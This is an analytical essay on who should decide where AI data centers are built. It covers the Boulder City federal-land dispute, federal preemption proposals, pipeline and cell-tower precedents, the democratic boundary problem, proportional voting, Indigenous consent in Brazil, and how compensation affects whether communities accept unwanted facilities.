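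Boulder City's planning commission voted 6–1 against the data center on May 20, according to a letter from the area's representative in Congress, Dina Titus (Titus (2026)). The city council had the final say. Las Vegas Weekly's *Boulder City residents rally against data center* reported in June that the company might apply to use adjacent federal land if the council turned it down. The company withdrew its application before the council voted and moved the project less than half a mile.

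The federal Bureau of Land Management approved the new site on June 26 without a public hearing. Its *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* describes the approval as consistent with President Trump's 2025 order on permitting. Accounts differ on whether the site is inside the city limits. Either way, the city will have to provide emergency services and some utilities, and Plautz reported that the project would bring the city no revenue. The company said it wanted the city to be able to benefit wherever the data center was located.

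The bureau reused the environmental study from a 19 MW solar farm it had approved on the same land in 2023. It filled in a checklist called a determination of NEPA adequacy. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study a project's effects before approving it. Agencies normally use the checklist for a project much like one they have already studied, such as another well at an approved oil site.

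Boulder City and a coalition of environmental groups appealed to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges inside the Interior Department. On September 1 the board froze the approval. According to Solis (2026), in *Judge halts data center construction on public land*, the board found that the bureau had probably acted arbitrarily by treating the two projects as "substantially the same". It also found that construction would probably do permanent harm, which outweighed the company's temporary loss from a delay.

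The bureau's paperwork gave the construction time of both projects as 12 to 18 months, although the solar farm would have taken 12 and the data center 18. Beatty Wozniak's *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026) reports that the board thought this wording hid a 50% increase in construction impacts. The law firm adds that the board weighed the national priority on AI but applied the same environmental standard it uses for pipelines and oil wells.

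Weeks later, the bureau asked for its own approval to be set aside so that it could reconsider the application, according to *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (Groetzinger, 2026). The project was still in dispute on December 2, when KSBY published *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026).

So far Boulder City has delayed the building but has not gained the power to block it. Environmental review requires an agency to study the harm, but not to avoid it. The bureau could write a proper study and approve the same building again over the council's objections. The study would still help residents by putting the noise, water use and traffic on record before construction.

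Groetzinger, who writes for a conservation group, also doubts that the bureau can use this kind of permit at all. The 1976 law on public land lists uses for a right-of-way, including pipelines, power lines and roads, but it doesn't mention data centers. The bureau would probably have to rely on a catch-all clause for other facilities "in the public interest". Groetzinger argues that data centers mainly benefit private industry. That alone doesn't rule them out, since private companies also own most pipelines. But no court has applied the clause to a data center, and the bureau could avoid the question by offering a lease, as it already does for marinas and farms.

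Under the same law, right-of-way permits must also comply with state siting and environmental standards that are stricter than federal ones, which is another drawback for developers. Nevada could therefore probably set noise or water limits that apply on the federal site, even though Boulder City can't.

The outcome could affect many other places. Groetzinger counts at least 16 further applications for data centers on the bureau's land, and the bureau is reportedly considering a 3,700-acre campus near Twin Falls, Idaho. The Energy Department has identified 16 of its own sites for data centers, including one in Paducah, Kentucky, where a $100 billion, 1.8 GW campus is proposed, according to Center for Western Priorities' *Data Center Doug wants to manufacture intelligence on your public lands* (2026).

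### What the July 2025 order changed

*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, directs the Interior and Energy departments to find federal land for data centers and authorize projects there. It also speeds up federal permits for projects that need more than 100 MW. Four cabinet secretaries can add other projects, and the order sets no criteria for choosing them.

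MultiState notes that the order doesn't override state permitting, zoning or energy regulation. A developer building on private land can get every federal permit quickly and still be turned down by the county commission.

But the order and related policies have reduced residents' say in federal decisions. The Army Corps of Engineers now lets data center developers skip the public notice period for some Clean Water Act permits, Hoplamazian reported. The Environmental Protection Agency has proposed letting construction begin before a data center has its air permit, and no longer requiring public participation for another permit. These changes matter to people downwind, who often have no vote on zoning and can object only during environmental permitting.

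The order doesn't seem to have sped up construction much. Ben Schifman of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors faster building, told Hoplamazian that he saw little or no change in permitting overall. He considers local zoning, state permits, grid connections and supply chains bigger constraints than federal permits. The computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled about every seven months since late 2024. Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI found no clear acceleration in this trend, though he said construction might have slowed without the orders.

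### Grid connections

The federal government has more power over the electric grid than over land. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, while states regulate retail sales and local distribution lines.

A large data center buys power at retail, which states regulate, but may need to connect directly to the interstate transmission system, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider regulating such connections for customers above 20 MW. State regulators had reason to worry, because a federal rule about who connects and when could limit their control over who pays.

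On June 18, 2026, FERC issued six orders on how grid operators connect large customers. It told the operators to address delays in their rules and costs that shift to other ratepayers. Connections can take six or seven years and will speed up only when the regional operators change their rules, as Hoplamazian points out.

States can still set retail prices, write large-load tariffs and decide whether a utility may build a power plant for a data center. Towns can still refuse to allow the data center. If a 500 MW project gets a grid connection in two years instead of six, but the county refuses to rezone the land, the developer has no site where it can use the power. Faster connections may strengthen a town's bargaining position, because a developer that can get power soon loses more from each month of delay.

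FERC's authority can also limit what states do to protect their residents. In 2016 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Maryland program that guaranteed a new power plant a price different from the one set in the regional capacity auction. A state that wants to shield households from that auction's prices has to do so without changing them.

### Preempting AI laws is a different question

Federal proposals to preempt state AI laws mostly concern how companies develop and use AI models. Congress could therefore override a state rule about chatbots for children without affecting a county's limit on generator noise.

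The Trump administration's December 2025 executive order calls for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws but exempt state laws on data centers. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank quoted by The Regulatory Review, calls the exemption narrow. The order also directs agencies to identify funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", with no exemption for data centers. A state might therefore worry about losing federal grants even if its data center rules were safe from preemption.

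In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* argues that the ban would also have stopped local governments from restricting data centers. That reading is debatable, since the ban was about AI models and systems, and zoning codes regulate buildings. But a developer would have tried the argument in court. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

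### Proposals for and against federal override

Calls for a stronger federal role have grown as towns and states refuse more projects. Overcash (2026) argues in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that the president already has the legal means to override state moratoria and should use them quickly. Scott Segal of the law firm Bracewell (2026) doesn't believe the country will decide against data centers, because they are "too important". Patteson and Merino (2026) report in *Daily on Energy* that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, remains firmly opposed to a pause.

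A president who tried to override local decisions about private land without Congress would face serious legal trouble. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it. The administration can approve projects on federal land, attach conditions to some grants, and sue a state if it believes the state's moratorium breaks federal law. Each of these powers affects some projects, but none clearly lets a president cancel a county's zoning decision.

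Some members of Congress want to move in the opposite direction. In June 2026 Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the Local Control Protection Act. Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- Developers could not sue a town or county in federal court for refusing a data center, if the refusal rested on documented findings about matters such as health, water or community character.
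- Federal agencies could not approve permits for a data center whose developer was challenging a local zoning refusal in any court.
- Projects that received federal incentives would need an enforceable community benefit agreement.

The ban on permits would probably matter more than the ban on federal lawsuits. Developers could still bring most zoning disputes in state courts, but a developer that needed a federal water permit would have to drop its lawsuit to get one. That would protect small towns from expensive cases, including towns that had broken their own zoning laws. A landowner with a good claim might have to abandon the claim or the project.

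The bill would not have helped Boulder City, where the council never issued a refusal and the developer never sued. Two other proposals fit that case better. TechRadar's *‘Our corrupt, AI-addicted President cannot be allowed to sacrifice our federal lands’* reported in August on a bill that would permanently ban AI data centers from federal land. In July, Titus was preparing a narrower bill that would make the Bureau of Land Management more open about data center approvals and stop it from putting data centers on land approved for other projects. That bill would still allow a data center on a remote federal site where few people objected.

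AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* asks Congress to let state and local governments keep control of permitting, and to make clear that the president can't use emergency powers to override zoning. No bill on either side had become law by early December. The permitting law that Trump signed on December 3 does not change zoning.

### Gas pipelines and cell towers

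If Congress decided to override local refusals, it could follow one of two older models. For interstate gas pipelines, a federal agency decides. For cell towers, the town still decides, but federal law limits the reasons it can give for refusing and how long it can take.

FERC approves interstate gas pipelines under a 1938 law. Since 1947, a company with FERC's approval has also been able to take the land it needs from owners who won't sell, though it must pay them. A town can comment on the route but can't use zoning to block the pipeline.

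States have kept some power even under this strong override. FERC approved the PennEast pipeline from Pennsylvania to New Jersey in 2018. New Jersey objected to the company taking state land, and in June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the company. Three months later the company cancelled the pipeline because it still lacked New Jersey's water quality permits. The new permitting law weakens states' power to object on those grounds, so a similar pipeline might get built in the future.

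Congress went further for the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which runs from West Virginia to Virginia. After years of lawsuits, the project needed a special act of Congress to get built. The act, passed in June 2023, ordered agencies to issue the remaining permits and barred courts from reviewing them. Gas began to flow a year later, by which time the cost had more than doubled to almost $8 billion.

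The Telecommunications Act of 1996 treats cell towers quite differently. Local governments still decide where towers go, within these limits:

| Federal limit | Effect on a town |
|---|---|
| Decide within a reasonable time | It can't win by stalling (regulators set 150 days for a new tower in 2009) |
| Give written reasons backed by evidence | A petition alone isn't enough |
| Don't effectively prohibit service | It can refuse a site, but not every site |
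| Don't refuse because of radio emissions that meet federal limits | It can't act on many residents' main fear |

The United States had about 30,000 cell sites at the end of 1996 and more than 400,000 by 2023. Growing demand for phones explains much of this increase, so the figures don't measure how much the law helped. But the industry was able to expand this much while towns kept a real, though limited, power to refuse particular sites.

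Under the last limit in the table, a board may not act on the concerns about radiation that residents bring to a hearing. If Congress copied this rule for data centers and barred towns from considering electricity bills or water, many residents would see the hearing as a formality. The limits on delay and on unexplained refusals would be easier to defend, because a town with good reasons can write them down.

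Bracewell also mentions long-distance power lines as a precedent, but they mostly show how hard an override can be to use. In 2005, Congress first let FERC overrule states on some lines. Courts then narrowed that power and struck down the designation of the areas where it applied, and no developer has yet built a line using it.

### Ministers overrule councils in England

Britain's national government has more direct control over planning than the US federal government does. When an English council refuses a project, the developer can appeal to a national inspector, who reconsiders the merits instead of only checking whether the council acted reasonably. A minister can also take over the appeal and decide it.

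In 2025 Angela Rayner, then the housing secretary, used this power to approve two large data centers that councils had refused, one at Abbots Langley in Hertfordshire and one at Iver in Buckinghamshire. Both were on land where planning policy strongly discourages building. Since January 2026, developers have also been able to ask the national government to treat a data center as a project of national significance. If it agrees, the national government makes the decision and the council writes a report on the local impact.

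Campaigners soon sued over the Iver approval because the government had not required a full environmental assessment. In January 2026 the government conceded its mistake and agreed that the court should cancel the permission. British ministers had clear legal authority to overrule the council, while the Bureau of Land Management may not have had clear authority in Nevada. Both governments nevertheless lost time by skipping the study of a project's effects.

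### National interest and hold-outs

The national-interest argument for overriding local decisions is that data centers serve the whole country, while the people living near them bear much of the harm and have good reason to refuse them. If every town refused, the country would lose something most of its people might want. West Virginia's legislators also appealed to national security.

This is a good argument for having enough data centers somewhere, but a much weaker one for any particular site. Boulder City's project would draw 167 MW, roughly 2% to 6% of the power that Han and colleagues project American data centers will add each year through 2028, so losing it would make little difference nationally. Local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion of projects in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review, but delayed projects may still open, and the largest data centers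 have kept growing at the same rate.

One owner or town along the route of a pipeline or power line can block it or demand an enormous payment. Data centers mostly avoid this hold-out problem because each needs only one willing town. Cell networks fall in between, since they need a tower in or near each place they serve.

Voters have favored restrictions in nearly all of the 2026 ballot measures, and several governors have also backed them. If refusals became so common that developers couldn't find sites even in places where the harm would be small, Congress would have a better reason to act. The cell tower rule against prohibiting service everywhere would then be a natural model, perhaps applied to whole states instead of towns.

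### Legitimacy and backlash

The best fairness argument for override is that a higher government can consider people downwind whom a town has little reason to consider, but this argument holds only if the higher government does consider them. The West Virginia and Nevada overrides both reduced the number of people with a say. West Virginia's law removes the town's vote without giving the downwind county one, and the Bureau of Land Management approved the Nevada site without studying its effects or consulting anyone nearby.

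Overriding local decisions can also increase opposition. Boulder City spokesperson Lisa LaPlante told Hoplamazian that residents became more outspoken after the federal approval, and the city began writing its own data center policies. Titus said that Nevadans dislike data centers but especially dislike "having the choice taken away from them". Hoplamazian also cites polling in which public opinion shifted 49 percentage points against data centers within months.

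The federal approval can't have caused most of this opposition. Before the bureau acted, Boulder City's planning commission had voted against the project and residents were collecting signatures for a ballot measure on future data centers. National opinion has also turned against projects that didn't involve federal land. The residents' testimony is decent evidence that the override added to their anger, but nobody has measured by how much.

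Even a small increase in other towns' likelihood of refusing could matter, because most projects still need local approval. Suppose the federal government forces through one 200 MW data center while developers are asking 20 towns to approve others of the same size. If the override makes each town five percentage points more likely to refuse, developers can expect to lose one of those 20 projects, which cancels out the one gained. If it affects 40 towns this way, they can expect to lose two, for a net loss of one data center.

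When a state overrides all its towns at once, angry towns can no longer refuse developers. Residents may then blame the legislators who passed the law, and can vote them out. That may be why so few governors now want to be seen helping developers.

Beatty Wozniak, whose clients are energy companies, warns that federal preemption of zoning gives a project "no political cover and no litigation cover", and advises developers to talk to the local community early. Staci Pies of INCOMPAS, a trade group, told Hoplamazian that the main obstacle is the time it takes to learn what a community wants and reach an agreement, which faster permits don't address.

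## How to decide who counts as affected

Pittsburgh's merger with Allegheny in 1906 passed only because Pennsylvania counted the two cities' votes together. The cities couldn't have settled the method of counting by a vote, because they would first have had to agree on whose votes to count.

In a 1983 essay, the political theorist Frederick Whelan called the question of who gets a vote the boundary problem. Every vote needs a list of voters, but voting on that list would require another list, and so on without end. Whelan concluded that democracy cannot solve the problem, and hoped that admitting this would help in "moderating the sometimes excessive claims that are made in its name". In practice, most electorates follow borders, such as the one between Mississippi and Tennessee, that were drawn long ago without regard to who would be affected by things like gas turbines.

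In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius disputes Whelan's conclusion by distinguishing democracy as a method of making decisions from democracy as an ideal. The method can't produce its own list of voters, but we can still use the ideal to judge one list better than another. This answers Whelan's philosophical point well, but in practice somebody without a mandate from the right voters still has to apply the ideal.

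### Everyone affected or everyone governed

The best-known proposal is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) explains the reasoning in terms of control, since people without a say are subject to forces they can do little about. Warren adds that the principle often conflicts with the usual view of who belongs in a political community.

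The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it covers far more people than it first seems to. The philosopher Robert Goodin explained why in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, and what they choose depends on who votes. To avoid this circularity, the voters have to include everyone whom any possible decision could affect. For example, if Mississippi had refused SpaceXAI's turbines in Southaven, the company might have put them in Arkansas or Texas. People there had a stake in Mississippi's choice even though the exhaust from Southaven may never reach them. Applied consistently, the argument gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

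*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's broad reading as the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then can't draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. One reply is to count only the people whom the options under consideration would probably affect. That would work reasonably well for a single power plant, but it gives power to whoever sets the options. A state that asks only whether to allow turbines in Southaven never has to hear from people near the other possible sites.

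A rival view gives a vote only to people who must obey the rules a decision makes. This fits ordinary elections well, because a legislature's laws bind the people who live under it, though Goodin points out that some laws also bind foreigners. A more serious objection here is that a decision can expose people to pollution without requiring them to obey anything. A resident of south Memphis breathes the exhaust from Southaven but doesn't have to obey Mississippi law at home, and so gets no vote under this view.

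Defenders can reply that a vote is the wrong remedy for harm from outside. In their view, people vote on the laws that govern them, and a higher law or a court should protect them from their neighbors. For Memphis, that would mean relying on Congress and the Clean Air Act. This reply holds only if the protection works, and the turbines ran for about a year without a permit.

### A say in proportion to stakes

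Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A stake is an effect on how well someone's life goes, so strong feelings alone don't entitle anyone to extra votes. On this view, equal voting is right when stakes are roughly equal, as in a national election, and local people should mostly make local decisions.

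Suppose a data center would be worth $100 a year to each of 600 residents and would cost each of the 400 people living beside its generators $500 a year. If each person gets one vote, the data center wins 600 to 400, but if votes are weighted by how much each person stands to gain or lose, it loses 200,000 to 60,000.

The general formula for the weight of person i's vote between options x and y is:

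wᵢ = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

Iᵢ(x) measures how well off person i is under option x. The function f can rise more slowly as people become better off, so the same loss counts for more when it falls on someone who has little. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if everyone votes according to their interests, this rule always picks the option with the highest total of f. Each pair of options needs its own weights, because someone may care a lot about whether a plant opens but little about which fuel it burns.

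Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even if officials could measure stakes this precisely, they would still need a vote, because stakes show how much a choice matters to people but not which side they are on. This argument is convincing for a town where some residents want the jobs and others want quiet. It is weaker for pollution, where everyone can guess how the people downwind would vote, and where whoever measures the stakes holds much of the power. They offer the rule only as a guide, not as a ready-made procedure.

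Supporters of the approach also disagree about how to weight votes. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects their interests. On that view, a poor household and a rich one that suffer equally get equally weighted votes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply their principle to companies as well as governments. They doubt that the freedom to quit makes up for having no voice at work, because workers lose a lot by quitting and poverty pushes people into bad jobs. If this is right, Facebook's moderators in Nairobi had a claim to a say in how many seconds they were allowed per post, even though they had signed contracts.

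### Who would decide about the Southaven turbines

The table applies the proportional rule to a real case, using estimates from Qiang and colleagues. Each row uses a different measure of what people have at stake.

| Measure of stakes | Mississippi | Tennessee | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated deaths from fine particles | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| The same deaths, leaving out the other states | 34% | 66% | – |
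| Residents of the nitrogen dioxide hotspot | 34.5% | 65.5% | 0% |

Mississippi, which made the decision alone, would be in the minority in every row.

Deciding whether to count the other states is harder. Their 47% of the deaths comes to about two a year among roughly 330 million people, an average risk of 1 in 160 million, compared with about 1 in 4 million in Mississippi and 1 in 5 million in Tennessee. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give some power to anyone with a stake, however small, so the other states' millions of tiny stakes would add up to almost half the say. If the other states are left out, Tennessee's share is nearly the same whether it is measured by deaths or by the hotspot. The match is partly luck, since both shares are uncertain, but it suggests that the two measures differ mostly in how they count people far away.

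The state would still be the wrong electorate if the turbines were moved away from its borders. Qiang and colleagues estimated that if a similar fleet ran at several other planned projects, some of them 125 to 200 km from a state line, at most about 52% of the damage would stay in the state.

So far only the people harmed have had a say. The company's owners and Grok's users also have a stake, and including them could reverse the result. The estimated damage is $49 million a year, and the fleet's emission rates imply that it generates about 5 million MWh a year. The owners and users would therefore have most of the say if that power were worth more than about $10 per MWh to them. A company that rents turbines to avoid waiting for the grid probably values early power at much more than that.

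The same thing happens in the invented example of the downwind county, where a vote weighted by stakes approves the project by $110 million to $25 million a year. The $85 million margin equals the project's net gain because such a vote reproduces a cost-benefit test. The county has its fair share of the vote but loses, and is still exposed to the smoke. It would win only if each dollar it lost counted for more than 4.4 times as much as a dollar gained elsewhere, which f allows if the county is poor enough.

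The people downwind would have a better chance if the vote were instead about whether new turbines must have selective catalytic reduction (SCR), equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from their exhaust. Over 30 years, the health benefits of SCR are about 1.5 to 1.6 times its cost, so the people who would breathe cleaner air would hold about 60% of the say and could require it. If the vote counted only one year of use, they would hold about 15%. Whoever words the question and picks the period can therefore decide the outcome.

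It is even harder to give a vote to everyone affected by climate damage, because many of them live abroad or are not yet born. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that today's voters act as trustees for future generations. That is probably the only option, but it relies on the goodwill of people who benefit now.

### Consent for Indigenous peoples

Indigenous peoples already have a right to take part through free, prior and informed consent. This right depends on land and history instead of a measured stake. "Free" means without pressure, "prior" means before the government approves a project, and "informed" means with a full account of what the project would do.

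Under Article 32 of the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, governments must consult Indigenous peoples in good faith to obtain their consent before approving any project that affects their lands. The declaration isn't a treaty, so it does not bind governments by itself. The International Labour Organization's 1989 Convention 169 does bind the about two dozen countries that have ratified it, including Brazil. It requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples about measures that may affect them directly, with the aim of reaching agreement.

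Neither text gives a general veto, so a government that consults properly but fails to get agreement can usually go ahead. Exceptions include the declaration's bans on moving people off their land or storing hazardous materials there without their consent. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further, ruling in a case against Suriname that large projects with a major impact on a people's territory need that people's consent. Brazil accepts the court's jurisdiction.

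Someone who lives just as close to a project but isn't Indigenous gets no such right, which looks unfair if only present harm matters. The best defense of this difference draws on the boundary problem. Many Indigenous peoples governed themselves before the state existed and never agreed to join its electorate. They are now usually a small minority in it, so an equal vote does little to make up for being included without their agreement.

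A data center that the developer Omnia is building in northeastern Brazil is now testing the right. The site is in the port and industrial complex of Pecém, in the municipality of Caucaia, with about 200 billion reais of investment planned by 2035. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has contracted for all of the initial 200 MW. Levi (2026), in *Povo Anacé denuncia violações de direitos com instalação de data center*, writes that the Anacé people traditionally occupy land in Caucaia and the neighboring municipality. Briefly's *The Anace Indigenous people are protesting TikTok's construction* reports that one of their leaders, Roberto Ytaysaba, says they don't oppose progress that respects communities, nature and Convention 169.

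The Anacé filed a formal complaint in August 2025 to suspend the environmental permitting, according to Rest of World's *Brazil* (2025). Construction began anyway in January 2026. In July, Brazil's National Human Rights Council visited three Anacé territories to investigate, according to Brasil de Fato's *Missão do Conselho Nacional dos Direitos Humanos investiga impactos socioambientais e territoriais* (2026).

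In September, federal prosecutors and public defenders sued. They want the court to bar the state environmental agency from issuing an operating license until the Anacé are consulted and the developer produces a full environmental impact study, according to CNN Brasil's *MPF e DPU pedem paralisação de mega data center do TikTok* (2026). The state had used a simplified licensing process. Diário do Nordeste's *MPF e DPU protocolam na Justiça ação contra data center do TikTok* (2026) reported that the state of Ceará and the municipality also became defendants after the judge's initial order.

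Omnia expects no delay. Its director for Ceará, Wellyson Costa, said the requests concern only the operating phase, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Omnia segue cronograma de Data Center do TikTok no Ceará* (2026). By then the company had finished the structure of the first building and was about to start the second, with opening planned for July 2027. Fischer (2026), in *Entidades pedem paralisação imediata das obras do data center do TikTok*, reported that four civil society groups had asked for construction to stop at once. New American limits on chip exports may delay the project more than the lawsuit. Machado da Costa (2026), in *Restrições dos EUA a chips ameaçam data center bilionário do TikTok*, reported in November that the limits could upset its timetable.

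The prosecutors are asking for consultation, not consent, so the Anacé would not gain a veto even if the court granted their full request. Consultation could still get them limits on noise and water use. But it would no longer be "prior" in any useful sense, because everyone involved will know that a court will be reluctant to leave two finished buildings empty.

### Ways to take part without a vote

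People outside a border can influence a decision without joining the electorate. They can comment on it, send a representative to a regional board, or sue. Commenting and suing have the advantage that nobody needs to list the affected people in advance. Those who think a project harms them come forward, and an agency or a court examines the claim.

The Clean Air Act already requires some notice across state lines. Before a state issues an operating permit to a major polluter, it must notify any bordering state whose air may get worse and any state within 50 miles. If the permitting state rejects their recommendations, it must explain why in writing. Most European countries have a similar duty toward each other under the 1991 Espoo Convention, which also lets the public in the neighboring country comment. The United States signed that treaty but never ratified it.

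Public comment works only if the project needs a permit, and Southaven's temporary turbines did not need one. Qiang and colleagues report that when people raised the turbines during the review of the permanent plant, the state agency treated the turbines as outside the review because they needed no permit. Even when a project does need a permit, the agency can read every comment without changing anything.

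A regional board can refuse a project. The Delaware River Basin Commission, founded in 1961, gives one vote each to Delaware, New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania and the federal government. It reviews large water withdrawals, so a data center that drew a million gallons a day from its own wells in the basin would need its approval. In 2021 it banned hydraulic fracturing in the basin. A similar board for air pollution around Memphis would give Tennessee a real say, though with one vote per state, Tennessee and Mississippi could deadlock. Both states would also have to agree to create the board, and Mississippi would give up power for little in return.

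Plaintiffs can sue over pollution from another state without that state's cooperation. In 1907 the Supreme Court sided with Georgia against copper companies in Tennessee whose sulfur fumes were killing forests across the state line. Downwind residents today rely mainly on the Clean Air Act, as the NAACP is doing over Southaven. But courts can enforce only existing legal rights, and plaintiffs usually can't sue until a polluter has broken the law.

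Faster evidence would help. Qiang and colleagues found that the satellite data could reveal the Southaven pollution by May 2026, the second month of the fleet's rapid spring expansion.

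## How communities are paid, and when payment wins agreement

People who have no vote on a project may still accept it if those who gain from it pay them enough. In the invented example of the downwind county, the distant city gains $100 million a year and the county loses $25 million, so any yearly payment between those amounts would leave both better off. Such deals are rare in practice, and an offer of money sometimes makes people oppose a project more strongly.

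### Why a good deal can fail

Making a deal takes time and money. If 100,000 downwind households each lose $40 a year, they lose $4 million in total, but hardly any would spend a weekend negotiating over $40. *Facility Siting and Public Opposition* (O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson, 1983) points out that people next door to a site can organize more easily because they live in a known place and often know one another. A developer therefore has more reason to pay the neighbors than to pay the larger number of people farther away.

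The two sides may also disagree about the harm. O'Hare and colleagues write a neighbor's expected net cost as:

E = Σ pᵢCᵢ − Σ qⱼBⱼ − M

Here Cᵢ is the cost of a possible harm, Bⱼ is the value of a possible benefit, and M is the money the neighbor receives. The probabilities pᵢ and qⱼ are the neighbor's own estimates, so someone who distrusts the developer will expect more harm and less benefit.

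Suppose a neighbor sees a 50% chance that a data center will lower the value of their house by $40,000, while the developer sees a 10% chance. The neighbor wants at least $20,000, but the developer thinks $4,000 is fair. A guarantee to cover any loss in value could settle the disagreement. The developer expects the guarantee to cost $4,000, but it is worth $18,000 to a neighbor who is 90% sure the company would pay. A guarantee works less well for illness, because nobody can tell which heart attacks the data center's exhaust caused.

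People also tend to ask for more money to accept a loss than they would pay to avoid it. In 2002 the economists John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies and found that people asked for about seven times as much as they would pay, on average. The gap was larger for things people don't normally buy and sell, such as clean air. A deal can therefore look possible or impossible depending on whether residents start with a right to quiet or the company starts with a right to make noise.

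Unequal power can lower the payment a community accepts. A town that can't afford to repair its school may accept much less money than a rich suburb would for the same noise. Both sides may prefer the deal to no deal, but the low price reflects the town's poverty as well as the harm.

Compensation gives opponents a reason to negotiate. In an example from O'Hare and colleagues, a facility would leave a neighbor 10 units worse off, and a deal would pay the neighbor 13. If fighting the project has an even chance of stopping it, the neighbor expects to lose 5 by fighting. If negotiating brings a 60% chance that the facility is built with payment, a 20% chance that it is built without payment, and a 20% chance that nothing is built, the expected loss is only 0.2. Without the chance of payment, negotiating has no advantage over fighting and may make the neighbor look weak.

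### Auctions and the Massachusetts law

In *Not On My Block You Don't*, Michael O'Hare (1977) proposed letting communities set their own price through an auction, in which each would bid the compensation it needed to accept an unwanted facility.

Suppose a facility would cost three towns $8 million, $12 million and $20 million a year. If the lowest bidder receives its own bid, the first town has a reason to ask for almost $12 million. Economists later suggested paying the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid instead. The first town would then receive $12 million for bidding its true cost of $8 million, so it would gain nothing by exaggerating.

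The auction can still choose the wrong town if the harm crosses a border. If the facility would cost the first town $8 million and a neighboring town $10 million, the total harm is $18 million, compared with $12 million in the second town. *Hazardous Facility Siting When Cost Information is Private* analyzes this problem by allowing each community's cost to vary with the site chosen. A workable procedure can exist, but the payments that give communities a reason to report their costs honestly often conflict with common views of who deserves compensation.

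Massachusetts tried negotiation instead of an auction. Its 1980 law on hazardous waste facilities required the host town and the developer to negotiate a package of payments and protections. The state gave towns money for expert advice, and neighboring towns could also seek compensation. If the talks failed, an arbitrator could settle the terms. O'Hare and Sanderson worked for the state while it developed the law, and Bacow joined the council that oversaw it.

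Developers made about half a dozen proposals in the law's first years, and none led to a facility. Residents generally accepted that the waste had to go somewhere. O'Hare and colleagues report that even in three towns that had won special laws in 1979 to keep such facilities out, only a tiny minority opposed safe processing altogether. But the political scientist Kent Portney surveyed people in five Massachusetts communities and found that offers of money changed few minds.

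The Massachusetts law's arbitration rule probably made things worse. O'Hare and colleagues wanted compensation to make people willing to accept a project, but under the rule a town that started talking could end up with terms it had never agreed to. Residents therefore had good reason to stop a project before the talks began.

### The Swiss survey

The best-known evidence that money can backfire comes from a 1993 survey by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee. They interviewed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss community that was a possible site for a nuclear waste repository. They asked whether residents would accept the repository, then asked again with an offer of yearly payments from the Swiss parliament to every resident.

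Support fell from 50.8% to 24.6%, or from about 155 people to 75, when payment was offered. In a second survey, of 206 people elsewhere in Switzerland, it fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). The size of the offer made no difference. In Wolfenschiessen, it ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year. When the researchers raised the offer to as much as $8,700 for those who had refused, only one person accepted.

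Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explained this as crowding out, in which a payment weakens someone's other reasons for doing something. Many residents had accepted the repository as a civic duty, and the offer of money made them see it as a sale instead.

People may also have taken the money as a sign of danger. When the researchers asked about this, only about 6% linked the size of the payment to the level of risk, though people may not always know what influenced them. Some residents might have refused in the hope of a better offer, but then more of them should have accepted the higher one. Others may have seen the money as a bribe, especially since the survey took place shortly before a referendum. The method could also have exaggerated the drop, because the same people answered both questions and the second invited them to reconsider.

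Wolfenschiessen's voters nevertheless approved the repository in 1994, after the developer had offered the community yearly payments. A real offer to the community, open to public debate, evidently didn't have the same effect as a hypothetical offer to individuals. The project still failed because voters in the surrounding canton of Nidwalden narrowly rejected it in 1995.

### Where payment has helped

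South Korea had more success by combining money with a vote. In 2003 the head of Buan county volunteered it for a nuclear waste site without residents' agreement. The national government promised generous aid, but violent protests followed and the plan collapsed. In 2005 the government offered 300 billion won, then almost $300 million, and let four places compete in referendums. The site went to Gyeongju, where 89.5% voted yes, the highest share of the four.

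This was close to O'Hare's auction, except that the places competed on votes instead of price. Money alone had clearly not been enough in Buan, but the vote wasn't the only change. The government had also dropped plans to store spent reactor fuel at the site. Critics alleged irregularities with absentee ballots.

Shared ownership may help too. In 2010 Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen compared attitudes to wind power on the Scottish island of Gigha, where residents owned the turbines, and in nearby Kintyre, where companies did. Gigha's residents were more positive, but the island had only three turbines, and people who already liked wind power may have been more willing to buy some.

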